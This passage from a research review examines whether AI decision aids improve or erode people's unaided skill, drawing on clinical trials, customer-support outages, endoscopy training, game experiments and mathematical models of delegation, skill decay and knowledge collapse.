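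Some of the evidence suggests that clinicians learned some medicine. First checks of the treatment also came back red less often, by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and a longer note can't correct a wrong choice of drug. But by the time a clinician entered a treatment, she might already have seen alerts about the same patient's history and diagnosis, which could have led her to a better choice. Earlier alerts can't explain much of the improvement in first checks of the history, but that is the section where fuller notes do most to prevent red results.

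The ratings can't settle the question, because physicians scored the final record, after the clinician had responded to any alerts. Penda's system also logs the text sent to the model at each check, so physicians could rate first drafts from the beginning and end of the study. If the later drafts contained fewer errors, it would be much harder to argue that clinicians had only learned to avoid alerts. A withdrawal test would be better, since people may write differently when they know software will check their work, but Korom and colleagues don't report one.

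### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

A second Penda study measured what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigned each clinical officer's patients as a group. The trial covered 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

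The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician who had the tool and only 401 saw one who didn't. Adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

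The trial could miss a worthwhile benefit because so few treatments failed. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent would take about 10,800 patients in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The researchers' allowance for differences between clinicians raises that to about 16,000, more than three times the number they had.

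A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated 2,000 of the records. Records from clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes, compared with records from clinicians without it. But clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so a better record doesn't prove that the clinician knew more.

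Neither Penda study tested clinicians with the tool removed, but together they created a good opportunity to do so. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, and many of the same clinicians probably took part. If Penda randomized clinicians for the trial without regard to their group in the first study, about half of the trial's comparison group would have used AI Consult for the previous 11 weeks, and the rest would never have had it. Comparing the two halves would measure the tool's lasting effect. With about 25 clinicians in each half, only a large difference would be detectable, but the comparison would need no new patients. Agweyu and colleagues don't report this comparison, though they say that reliance on the tool could erode skills and call for research on designs that prevent this.

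Any lasting learning would also have made the tool look less useful in the trial, because former users in the comparison group would have kept better habits from using it, narrowing the gap between the groups.

### Customer-support agents during outages

When a system fails unexpectedly, researchers can measure how well people perform without it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse.

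Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that during unexpected outages of the assistant, agents were still more productive than they had been before they started using it. The gains were largest among agents who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

Outages have an advantage over planned tests because nobody can prepare for them or choose when they happen. But an agent's improvement over their own past performance doesn't show that the assistant had a lasting effect, because agents without it may have improved just as much over the same months.

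Support agents improve considerably with practice. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Those who followed the suggestions closely improved more, which makes practice a less likely explanation for the whole gain, since practice alone wouldn't obviously favour them. However, they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

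If the learning is real, much of what agents learned probably came from their colleagues. Brynjolfsson et al. think the assistant picked up the habits of the most productive agents and spread them to the rest, and they found that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Engelbart's architect passed on knowledge to a colleague in a similar way. But the agents saw good replies while working, with a customer waiting for each one, and weren't looking for a lesson.

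### Trainees who learned with marks on the screen

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined whether endoscopists who train with an aid do worse without it. The researchers compared six endoscopists at one Polish centre, three who had trained with software that marks possible growths on the screen and three who had trained without it. Each had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The comparison used the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without the aid after training.

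| | Trained with the aid | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| At least one sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| At least one advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical inspection time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference in adenoma detection was 5.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 7.6. That interval is much too narrow because it was calculated as if the results came from 6,000 independent patients, when only six people performed the colonoscopies. Some endoscopists find more adenomas than others, regardless of how they trained. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent.

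If endoscopists' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of three has a standard error of 5 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 4.1 points, even if each person examines an unlimited number of patients. Chance variation among patients raises it to about 4.3. A gap of at least 5.3 points in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five.

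The study was also retrospective and not randomized. The trainees had different mentors, and the researchers had no record of how many adenomas the trainees found during training. The researchers excluded later colonoscopies done with the aid, so some of the endoscopists may have kept using it on other days. The result is still encouraging, because it comes from a long period of unaided work and shows no sign that the aid had held these trainees back. The Norwegian trial had too few colonoscopies by less experienced doctors to show whether they kept their gains.

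Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the aid's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every mark looks closely at many harmless folds, and may get into the habit of inspecting the bowel slowly. The longer inspection times fit this idea, but data on inspection time were missing for 38 per cent of the colonoscopies. The marks also leave most of the work to the trainee.

### Players who followed a dining guru

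People may learn about a task without getting better at it, so some researchers test knowledge directly. Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, using an online game called Diner's Dilemma. Three diners split the bill equally, and each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive, more nutritious lobster. Players score points for nutrition relative to the price they pay. Each is tempted to order lobster because the others pay most of the cost, but all three do worse if everyone orders lobster than if everyone orders hot dogs.

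Each of the 529 participants played about 180 rounds with two simulated diners, whose strategy changed twice. Players could point at an on-screen adviser, the Dining Guru, to see which dish it recommended. Before and after the game, they answered 11 questions about the prices, the scoring and the best response to different strategies. Their average score rose from 73.5 to 77.3 per cent, a gain of less than half a question.

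Some players got versions of the adviser that explained its advice, let them explore different situations, or made random errors. Rodriguez and colleagues expected all three features to help people learn, but each feature on its own made them learn less. The plainest adviser worked best, possibly because it soon settled on one answer, which gave players a steady example to learn from. The adviser with errors changed its recommendation almost every round, which made it hard to work out a pattern.

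Every player had some version of the adviser, so the experiment can't show whether people would have learned as much, or more, from playing the 180 rounds without one. In a companion experiment, 526 people chose films with the help of a recommender, and their scores on a quiz about films in general fell from 45.0 to 42.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that someone who is recommended mostly horror films may come to believe that horror films are the most highly rated. An aid can therefore teach people something false about a subject even if every recommendation suits them.

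### Learning from systems that are stronger than people

The assistant for support agents probably spread knowledge that some agents already had. A system that is better than every human expert might teach people something that no one knows. Go and chess are good tests of this, because programs play both games far better than people do, and players can study the programs' moves.

The program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals later began to train with similar programs. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. For example, if the chance is 52 per cent after the player's move and would have been 55 per cent after the program's, the player's move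 is 3 percentage points worse.

The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, but it clearly improved once such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played in the same situation before, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past. If players had only memorised the programs' favourite openings, they would have had little to guide them once a game left those openings. However, some of the new moves could have come from a program.

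Tournament games test unaided performance repeatedly over years. But nearly all professionals had access to the programs, so there is no comparable group that never had them, and other changes in training could have contributed. The moves were also evaluated by a program, much as the clinicians' entries were evaluated by AI Consult. This is less of a problem in Go, because a program's wins are evidence that its evaluations are sound, whereas a model's positive rating of a medical record doesn't show that the patient recovered.

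Players have to work out for themselves what a Go program's moves have in common. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such patterns from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these numbers that distinguish AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from inferior ones. Each direction is a candidate concept, though it has no name and may have no simple description.

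Most candidate concepts would be useless to a player, so the researchers kept only those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another chess network could learn from examples and use in new positions. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept especially well.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. Since the final positions were new, remembering the solutions wouldn't have been enough. But the grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to the type of puzzle, and with four people it is hard to tell. Schut and colleagues also picked the test positions to illustrate the concepts, whereas in a real game a player has to notice unprompted that a concept applies.

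Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri took a simpler approach, using machine learning to produce short written tips. They built a game in which people run a virtual kitchen and assign tasks to workers with different strengths. Their algorithm used records of earlier play to estimate how much each decision affected the final result, then searched simple rules for the one that would most improve people's results if they followed it. A rule would score poorly if it corrected a common but harmless habit or if people already followed it.

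In randomised experiments, people who received the algorithm's tip did better than people who received no tip or a tip from a simpler source. They also found good strategies that the tip didn't mention, which suggests that they were thinking about the game as well as following the tip. A one-line tip is easy to remember, so people can keep using it after the software is gone. The kitchen game is small and self-contained, though. In a grid control room, a rule such as "check the fans before adding load to a warm transformer" would have exceptions that might never have appeared in the algorithm's records.

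### What the cases have in common

| People | What the aid gave them | Test without the aid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians at Penda | Comments on their own entries | None | Colleagues without the tool, at random |
| Support agents | Suggested replies | Outages | Their own earlier work |
| Trainee endoscopists | Marks on the screen | 1,000 colonoscopies each | Three other trainees, not at random |
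| Diner's Dilemma players | A recommended dish | Quiz only | Players with other versions |
| Go professionals | A program's moves | Tournament games | Play before the programs existed |
| Chess grandmasters | Solutions to positions | New positions | Their own earlier scores |
| Kitchen players | A short rule | Play with only the tip | Players with other tips or none, at random |

In most of these cases, people got feedback on something they had done themselves. Penda's clinicians and the grandmasters made an attempt before they saw the aid's advice. The support agents saw the suggestion first but still got feedback from the customer, so trying first may matter less than having to use the advice and find out whether it worked. But feedback doesn't guarantee learning. The guided mathematics tutor also responded to students' own attempts, and it didn't significantly improve their exam results.

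People in these cases also used their aids repeatedly. The typical Penda clinician with the tool handled 395 visits during the first study, the trainee endoscopists performed at least 500 colonoscopies with their aid, and Go professionals have used their programs for years. Most of the experiments in which beginners learned less lasted an hour or less, which may be too short for people to notice a pattern in an aid's advice. But the experienced endoscopists in Poland also used an aid repeatedly for months, and they found fewer adenomas without it afterwards.

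The difference may be that those endoscopists had little left to learn from the software. They had already performed thousands of colonoscopies, so the software mostly marked things they already knew how to find. A new support agent sees replies she wouldn't have thought of, and a Go professional sees moves no one had considered. The best support agents, who probably knew most of what the assistant could suggest, gained little from it. If this explanation is right, an aid that teaches a beginner could weaken her skills once she is an expert.

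A rule that people can apply seems helpful but not necessary. The kitchen players had a rule in words, and AI Consult gave a reason and an action with each alert, but the grandmasters had only examples. Rules are easier to remember than examples, but also easier to follow without understanding. A clinician who always records the temperature, if only to avoid a pop-up, has a habit that will help some patients even when the software is off, but it won't help her with a patient who has a normal temperature and an illness she has never seen.

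## What do mathematical models predict about skill and reliance over the long run?

Most mathematical models of long-term use predict that an aid can improve people's work at first and still leave them with less skill in the end. Several also predict tipping points, where two people who start out almost alike end up far apart. These predictions depend on assumptions about how people learn, forget and decide when to use the aid, so they aren't forecasts. But since most experiments last an hour or less and a career can last forty years, models are useful for showing what small effects would add up to if they continued, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

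### When people rely on whatever works better

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who does many similar tasks, some alone and some by handing them to a machine. Her skill, *θ*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided performance. Her delegation, *p*, is the share of tasks she hands over. Both change over time:

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − *Δpθ*]

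d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change. In the skill equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) represents learning. She learns only from the tasks she does herself, and learns faster when she has more left to learn. *Δpθ* represents forgetting, which increases with both the share of tasks she delegates and her current skill. *Δ* sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning.

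In the delegation equation, *θ*ₐ is the machine's skill. The learner's average error is (1 − *θ*)² and the machine's is (1 − *θ*ₐ)², so she delegates more if the machine does better than she does, and less if it does worse. *κ* sets how quickly her delegation habits change. The factors *θ*(1 − *θ*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

If an employer fixed the share of tasks delegated, *p*, there would be no tipping point. Learning and forgetting would balance at a skill of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *Δp*), whatever the learner's initial skill. With a decay strength *Δ* of 2, someone who always delegates a third of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5, and someone who always delegates a fifth ends up with 0.67.

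When the learner adjusts her own delegation, she drifts towards one of two extremes. Either she reaches a skill of 1 and delegates nothing, or she falls to 0 and delegates everything. Between them lies a tipping point, where two conditions hold. She is exactly as good as the machine, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and she practises just enough to stay that good. With *Δ* = 2 and a machine skill of 0.5, learning equals forgetting when:

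(1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 2*p* × 0.5, so *p* = 1/3

With a machine skill of 0.8, the condition is:

(1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 2*p* × 0.8, so *p* = 1/9, or about 0.11

The tipping point therefore moves from skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3 to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11. Learners seldom start exactly there, but a curve through that point separates all possible starting points by outcome. Learners who delegate more than the curve's value at their skill level end up with no skill, and those who delegate less end up fully skilled. The curve rises with skill, so experts can delegate more than beginners and still end up fully skilled.

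### Why a better machine can leave more people with low skill

If a learner with a skill of 0.5 always delegated a fifth of her tasks, her skill would rise towards 0.67. If she starts at that rate with a machine whose skill is 0.5, she soon outperforms it, so she delegates less, learns even more and eventually becomes fully skilled. If the machine's skill is 0.8, it would still get better results than she would at 0.67, so she delegates more until she forgets faster than she learns, and she ends up unskilled.

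Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better machine never raises the boundary curve, so it never reduces the number of starting points that lead to low skill. The harm may not show in short-term results. A learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 per cent of her tasks to a machine with a skill of 0.5 starts with an average error of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. In the long run she delegates everything and her error settles at 0.25, while steady practice alone would have brought it close to zero.

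That last comparison depends on the strong assumption that anyone who practises long enough becomes perfect and so overtakes every imperfect machine. With a machine skill of 0.8, complete delegation leaves an error of only 0.04. If people's skill levelled off below the machine's, as it may in the medical tests where OpenAI's o1 far outscored physicians, delegating everything could produce better decisions than practice. The harm would then be that people couldn't work without the machine or catch its mistakes, and the basic model leaves out both problems.

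Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as qualitative and did not fit it to data. They found the same two outcomes in several variants, including one in which people learn something from delegated tasks. But in every variant, reliance responds to results and the learner doesn't plan ahead.

### Can people go back?

Low skill would matter less if people could easily regain it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people work either with or without AI and tend to copy others who get better results. In the simplest version, the value of work without AI equals the person's skill, *s*, which is at most 1. Work with AI has a fixed value, *b*, for everyone. Skill grows at a rate *λ*ᴴ(1 − *s*) while a person works without AI and shrinks at a rate *λ*ᴬ*s* while they use it.

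A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1, since their own work is worth 1. But once they have all lost their skill, a fall in *b* back below 1 isn't enough to return them to independent work. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, so she gets poor results and her colleagues have little reason to copy her. The population returns to independent work only if each person who gives up AI persuades, on average, more than one other to do so before she goes back to AI.

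If people's copying depends only weakly on results, this happens when *b* is below *ρ*/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is roughly twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider whether to use AI. With *ρ* = 0.4, the limit is 0.29. When copying depends more strongly on results, Lambiotte calculates a limit of 0.32, which rises to 0.49 if relearning is twice as fast. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the limit, because by then everyone has forgotten. It matters earlier, when only some people use AI, because faster forgetting lets a smaller group of users lead everyone else to use it.

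A temporary discount could therefore have permanent effects. Suppose experts earn 1 without AI, 0.7 with AI at its normal price, and 1.1 with AI during a promotion. They adopt AI during the promotion, and if the promotion lasts long enough for their skills to fade, they keep using AI afterwards. Everyone then earns 0.7 instead of 1. The people in the model stay stuck because each one decides alone and looks only at current results. An employer could free them by paying them all to practise without AI until their skills returned.

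Lambiotte shows that two such populations can have the same average skill and the same share of AI users but end up at opposite extremes, depending on how skill is distributed between users and non-users. Suppose half the people use AI, *b* is 0.7 and the average skill is 0.5. If the non-users have a skill of 0.9 and the users 0.1, the non-users get better results, and people start to give up AI. If everyone has a skill of 0.5, the users get better results, and people start to adopt it.

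Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, finds a similar lock-in for a single person whose access to a tool varies. In his simulations, people who have never learned a task lose what competence they have once the tool's availability exceeds about 38% of its maximum, while well-trained people keep theirs up to about 87%. Lost competence returns only after availability falls far below the level that caused the loss. The model also includes the tool's transparency, meaning how much of its working a user can reconstruct. A map, which shows how streets fit together, is more transparent than satellite navigation, which hides how it chose the route. In the model, even experts lose their competence if a tool is opaque enough. The exact thresholds come from the parameters Krakauer chose, so they don't apply to any real tool.

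### When the decision-maker can see the loss coming

It might seem that people would avoid losing skill if they knew what was happening. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that whoever sets a worker's use of AI knows exactly how it will affect her skill. Heavy use can still be the rational choice, even if it eventually makes her less productive than she was before AI. (By augmentation they mean higher output.)

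In the simplest version of their model, AI benefits all workers equally. A worker with skill *S* who uses AI for a share *u* of her work produces:

output = *S* + *αu* − *γu*²

Here *α* is the benefit of AI, and *γ* reduces that benefit as use grows, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Over time, a worker's skill moves towards (1 − *u*) times her full potential, where *u* is the share of her work that she uses AI for. Someone who uses AI for a quarter of her work therefore ends up with three-quarters of her full potential.

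Suppose the worker's potential, *α* and *γ* are all 1, her skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year, and she discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. She does best by using AI for 12.5 per cent of her work. Her output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then declines as her skill fades. After about seven years it drops below 1, and eventually settles at 0.98. Her discounted total output is still 10.16, compared with 10 if she had never used AI, because she gives more weight to the early gains.

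A manager who expects to leave in about three years, and so discounts the future by 33 per cent a year, would have the worker use AI for 26 per cent of her work. Her output would start at 1.19 and end at 0.93, and she would lose about a quarter of her skill. Discounted at her own rate, the total would be 9.97, so she would have been better off without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It can't happen to a worker who chooses for herself and bears all the consequences, since she could choose not to use AI.

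In this example, she loses only 0.3 per cent from the trap. She loses more if her skill has a value that the manager ignores, such as helping her find another job. If each unit of skill were worth an extra 0.5 a year to her, she would lose about 7 per cent. The danger therefore depends more on who controls the aid's use and who needs the skill later than on the aid itself.

In another version, AI helps less skilled workers more, so they use it most and practise least. In Caosun and Aral's example, everyone has a potential of 5. Workers who start with a skill below about 1.67 eventually lose all of it, and those who start above that reach 5. A tool that narrows the gap between colleagues in its first year could widen it later. However, the model assumes that people learn nothing from working with AI. The customer-support agents stayed more productive during outages, which suggests that they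 had learned from it.

### What should an aid show to someone who can learn?

An aid can also influence what people learn by selecting which facts to show them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from test results that an algorithm selects. The true risk is a weighted sum of the results. The doctor has her own beliefs about the weights, and each time she sees a test, her belief about that test's weight can move closer to the truth.

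Her average squared error has a simple form if the tests are independent and measured on a standard scale. Each hidden test adds the square of its true weight. Each test she sees adds the square of the difference between its true weight and the weight she gives it. Suppose a blood test has a true weight of 1 and a throat culture has a true weight of 0.6. She knows how to interpret the culture but gives the blood test a weight of 0, and the algorithm can show her only one result per patient:

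| Result shown | Error from blood test | Error from culture | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat culture | 1² = 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Blood test, before she learns its weight | (1 − 0)² = 1 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Blood test, after she learns it | 0 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.36 |

If she learns the weight from one patient, showing the blood test adds 0.36 to the error in the first round and saves 0.64 in every later round. Let each round count *δ* times as much as the one before, where *δ* is the discount factor. Teaching pays when:

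0.36 < 0.64 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = 0.64*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which means *δ* > 0.36

Almost any hospital would be patient enough for that. But if she needed 20 patients and made no progress until the last one, *δ* would have to exceed 0.95. Staff turnover has the same effect as impatience, because a doctor who leaves soon after learning the test brings the hospital little benefit.

The trade-off in this example exists only because the algorithm can show just one test. If it could show both tests, the error would be 1.00 in the first round, the same as with the culture alone, and zero afterwards, so teaching would add no error.

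Even when a decision aid can show a doctor every test, teaching her to use a test increases error at first if she misreads it badly enough. Noti and colleagues describe three tests with true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, to which the doctor gives weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Suppose one patient is enough for her to learn the true weights of the tests she is shown. Leaving out the test she overrates then gives an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, while showing all three gives 0.2525 for the first and zero after that. If all patients count equally, showing all three gives a lower total error when there are at least three patients.

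Noti and colleagues prove that when the facts are independent, no strategy beats choosing one set of facts and showing it every time. Learning about a test is useless if the doctor never sees that test again. If the test is worth teaching, she benefits longest by learning about it immediately. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, the more informative the set it should choose.

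This changes when the facts are correlated, as test results usually are. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) models people who use the facts they see to estimate the ones they don't. For example, a doctor who always sees chest X-rays and blood cultures can guess a patient's oxygen level, but she has never learned how much that level matters for pneumonia. The best plan is to vary the tests at first and then settle on one set. If the future counts almost as much as the present, showing the same tests throughout can be worse than this plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

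Even a mild correlation can be enough. Guan and colleagues take two equally important tests, both of which the doctor ignores at first, and again allow one result per patient. The algorithm should alternate between them if their correlation exceeds:

√[(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δ*/*α*²)]

In this formula, *α* is the factor by which each viewing reduces the error in her weight for a test. If each viewing halves the error and *δ* is 0.99, the limit is about 0.12. If she is less patient, with a *δ* of 0.9, the limit is 0.36.

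Both studies assume that the doctor finds out the true answer after every case. Where answers arrive late or never, as in breast screening, she would learn much more slowly.

### When private reliance thins shared knowledge

People who work out a problem for themselves sometimes add to what others know, as when a programmer fixes a rare fault and posts the solution online. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge when AI advice makes it less necessary for people to work problems out themselves.

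Each person in the model needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of her own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. Her effort improves her understanding of the case and also adds a little to general knowledge, but she ignores that addition because it benefits later generations almost exclusively. When AI gives her accurate advice about the case, she makes less effort and so adds less to general knowledge.

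The stock of general knowledge, *X*, measures how precisely the community understands a changing world. It develops from one generation to the next as follows:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / [*Σ*² + 1/(*X*ₜ + *λE*ₜ)]

*E* is the community's total effort, *λ* is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort produces, and *Σ*² is how much the world changes between generations. For example, if *Σ*² is 0.5, knowledge stays at 1 when effort contributes 1 per generation. If AI cuts that contribution to 0.5, knowledge drops to 0.86 in the next generation and would settle at 0.78 if the contribution stayed at 0.5. But with less general knowledge, understanding a particular case is worth less, so people make even less effort.

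Whether this decline can end in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 per cent. Suppose general knowledge is already scarce, effort is just sufficient to maintain it, and the stock of knowledge then falls to a quarter of its level. Maintaining the smaller stock takes only about a sixteenth of the original effort, but the reward for effort falls by about half. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which effort falls to (1/2)⁴, or a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a quarter and knowledge recovers, while with an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32 and knowledge keeps shrinking.

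When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the starting knowledge needed to avoid this collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy, every community collapses. When the elasticity is below 4, starting with little knowledge does not cause collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under some further conditions, people's long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

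The model implies a drastic policy, which a summary by the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary ban on AI systems that give such personal advice, until general knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps and doesn't require making AI worse. However, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that sharing through AI can backfire if one global system replaces several specialised ones.

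With an elasticity above 4, people would cut their effort by more than 94 per cent if the reward for it halved. That seems extreme for most professions, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that standards such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper doesn't estimate the elasticity. They propose measuring it in the field, but they define it as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, not to the reward for effort, so their measure couldn't be compared directly with the limit of 4.

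Critics also question the model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing proteins, and in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge, the worst outcome leaves some of that knowledge rather than none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations don't overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change its results on stability.

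The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop may mean that programmers are sharing less, or that they have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites. People may also use the time they save with AI to solve harder problems and publish the answers, which could increase shared knowledge.

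### Which assumptions have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured some of the separate steps in these models, but hardly any of the feedback that produces tipping points:

| Assumption | Where it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skill fades without practice | Huang and Vishnoi; Lambiotte; Krakauer; Caosun and Aral | Good for complete disuse, weaker for partial use |
| Working with the aid teaches nothing | Caosun and Aral; Lambiotte | Doubtful in some jobs |
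| People rely more on a machine that does better | Huang and Vishnoi | Mixed |
| Relearning is slow | Lambiotte | Very little |
| Effort has an elasticity above 4 | Acemoglu and colleagues | No estimate in their paper |

The fading of unused skills has the best evidence. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people's performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after a year without using a skill. That would put the average person below about 92 per cent of people who had just finished training. But most operators still do part of the work, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on how that affects their skills. The models also use the fraction of a skill that remains, which a loss in standard deviations doesn't show.

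The appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys that link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking, but notes that they don't establish a decline in skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, heavy use lowers skill and low skill increases use, so a correlation between the two can't show how strong either effect is.

People may also be slower to rely on good machines than Huang and Vishnoi assume, as participants in the signal detection experiments were. In the model, this would delay the loss of skill, because people who reject good advice keep practising. But players in the investment game seemed to follow the prediction more often as they got used to it.

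The models' least certain prediction is that tipping points exist. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, and suggests testing this by giving people more access to a tool and then returning access to its old level. Their skill should recover if there is no tipping point, but stay low if they have passed one. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial took an aid away, but its experienced endoscopists may never have relied on the aid enough to come near a tipping point.

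## Which ways of presenting help improve later unaided performance?

People seem to learn more when an aid leaves part of the reasoning to them or explains what is wrong with the answer they were likely to give. Making them wait for advice, or decide before they see it, can reduce over-reliance but doesn't reliably build skill. The evidence comes from a few experiments, mostly on everyday tasks such as comparing meals. The experiments that measured learning tested it within minutes of the practice.

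Suppose a junior doctor sees a woman with a cough, a slight fever, sudden breathlessness and one swollen calf. The doctor suspects pneumonia. Her aid's diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, usually from a leg. A designer could present this help in many ways:

| Design | What the doctor does first | What the aid then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | Nothing | "Probably a clot in the lungs", with reasons |
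| Wait | Thinks for 30 seconds | The same advice |
| On request | Presses a button if she wants help | The same advice |
| Decide first | Enters "pneumonia" | The same advice, which she can accept or reject |
| Information only | Nothing | "Swelling in one calf can be a sign of a clot" |
| Hint first | Asks for help | "Which finding does pneumonia not explain?" |
| Explain the choice | Enters "pneumonia" and her reasons | Comments on her reasons |
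| Contrast | Nothing | Why a clot fits better than pneumonia |
| Fading help | Depends on her record | Full advice at first, less as she improves |

Each design can affect three outcomes differently. Aided accuracy is whether the doctor diagnoses this patient correctly with the aid. Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it's right and rejecting it when it's wrong, for example when it suggests a clot but the patient has pneumonia and a calf swollen from an old injury. Later unaided skill is whether the doctor would recognise the next clot without the aid.

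### Waiting, asking or deciding first

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to make people think again before they act. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with a simulated AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals.

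Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once, in some cases with a statement of how confident it was. Others had to wait 30 seconds, press a button, or give their own answer first. The researchers analysed the three forcing designs as one group, and found no significant differences among them:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
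| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy with the AI stayed about the same. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other meals from about 72 to 67 per cent. This rough calculation suggests that people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the fall in over-reliance from 30 to 26 per cent could easily be due to chance.

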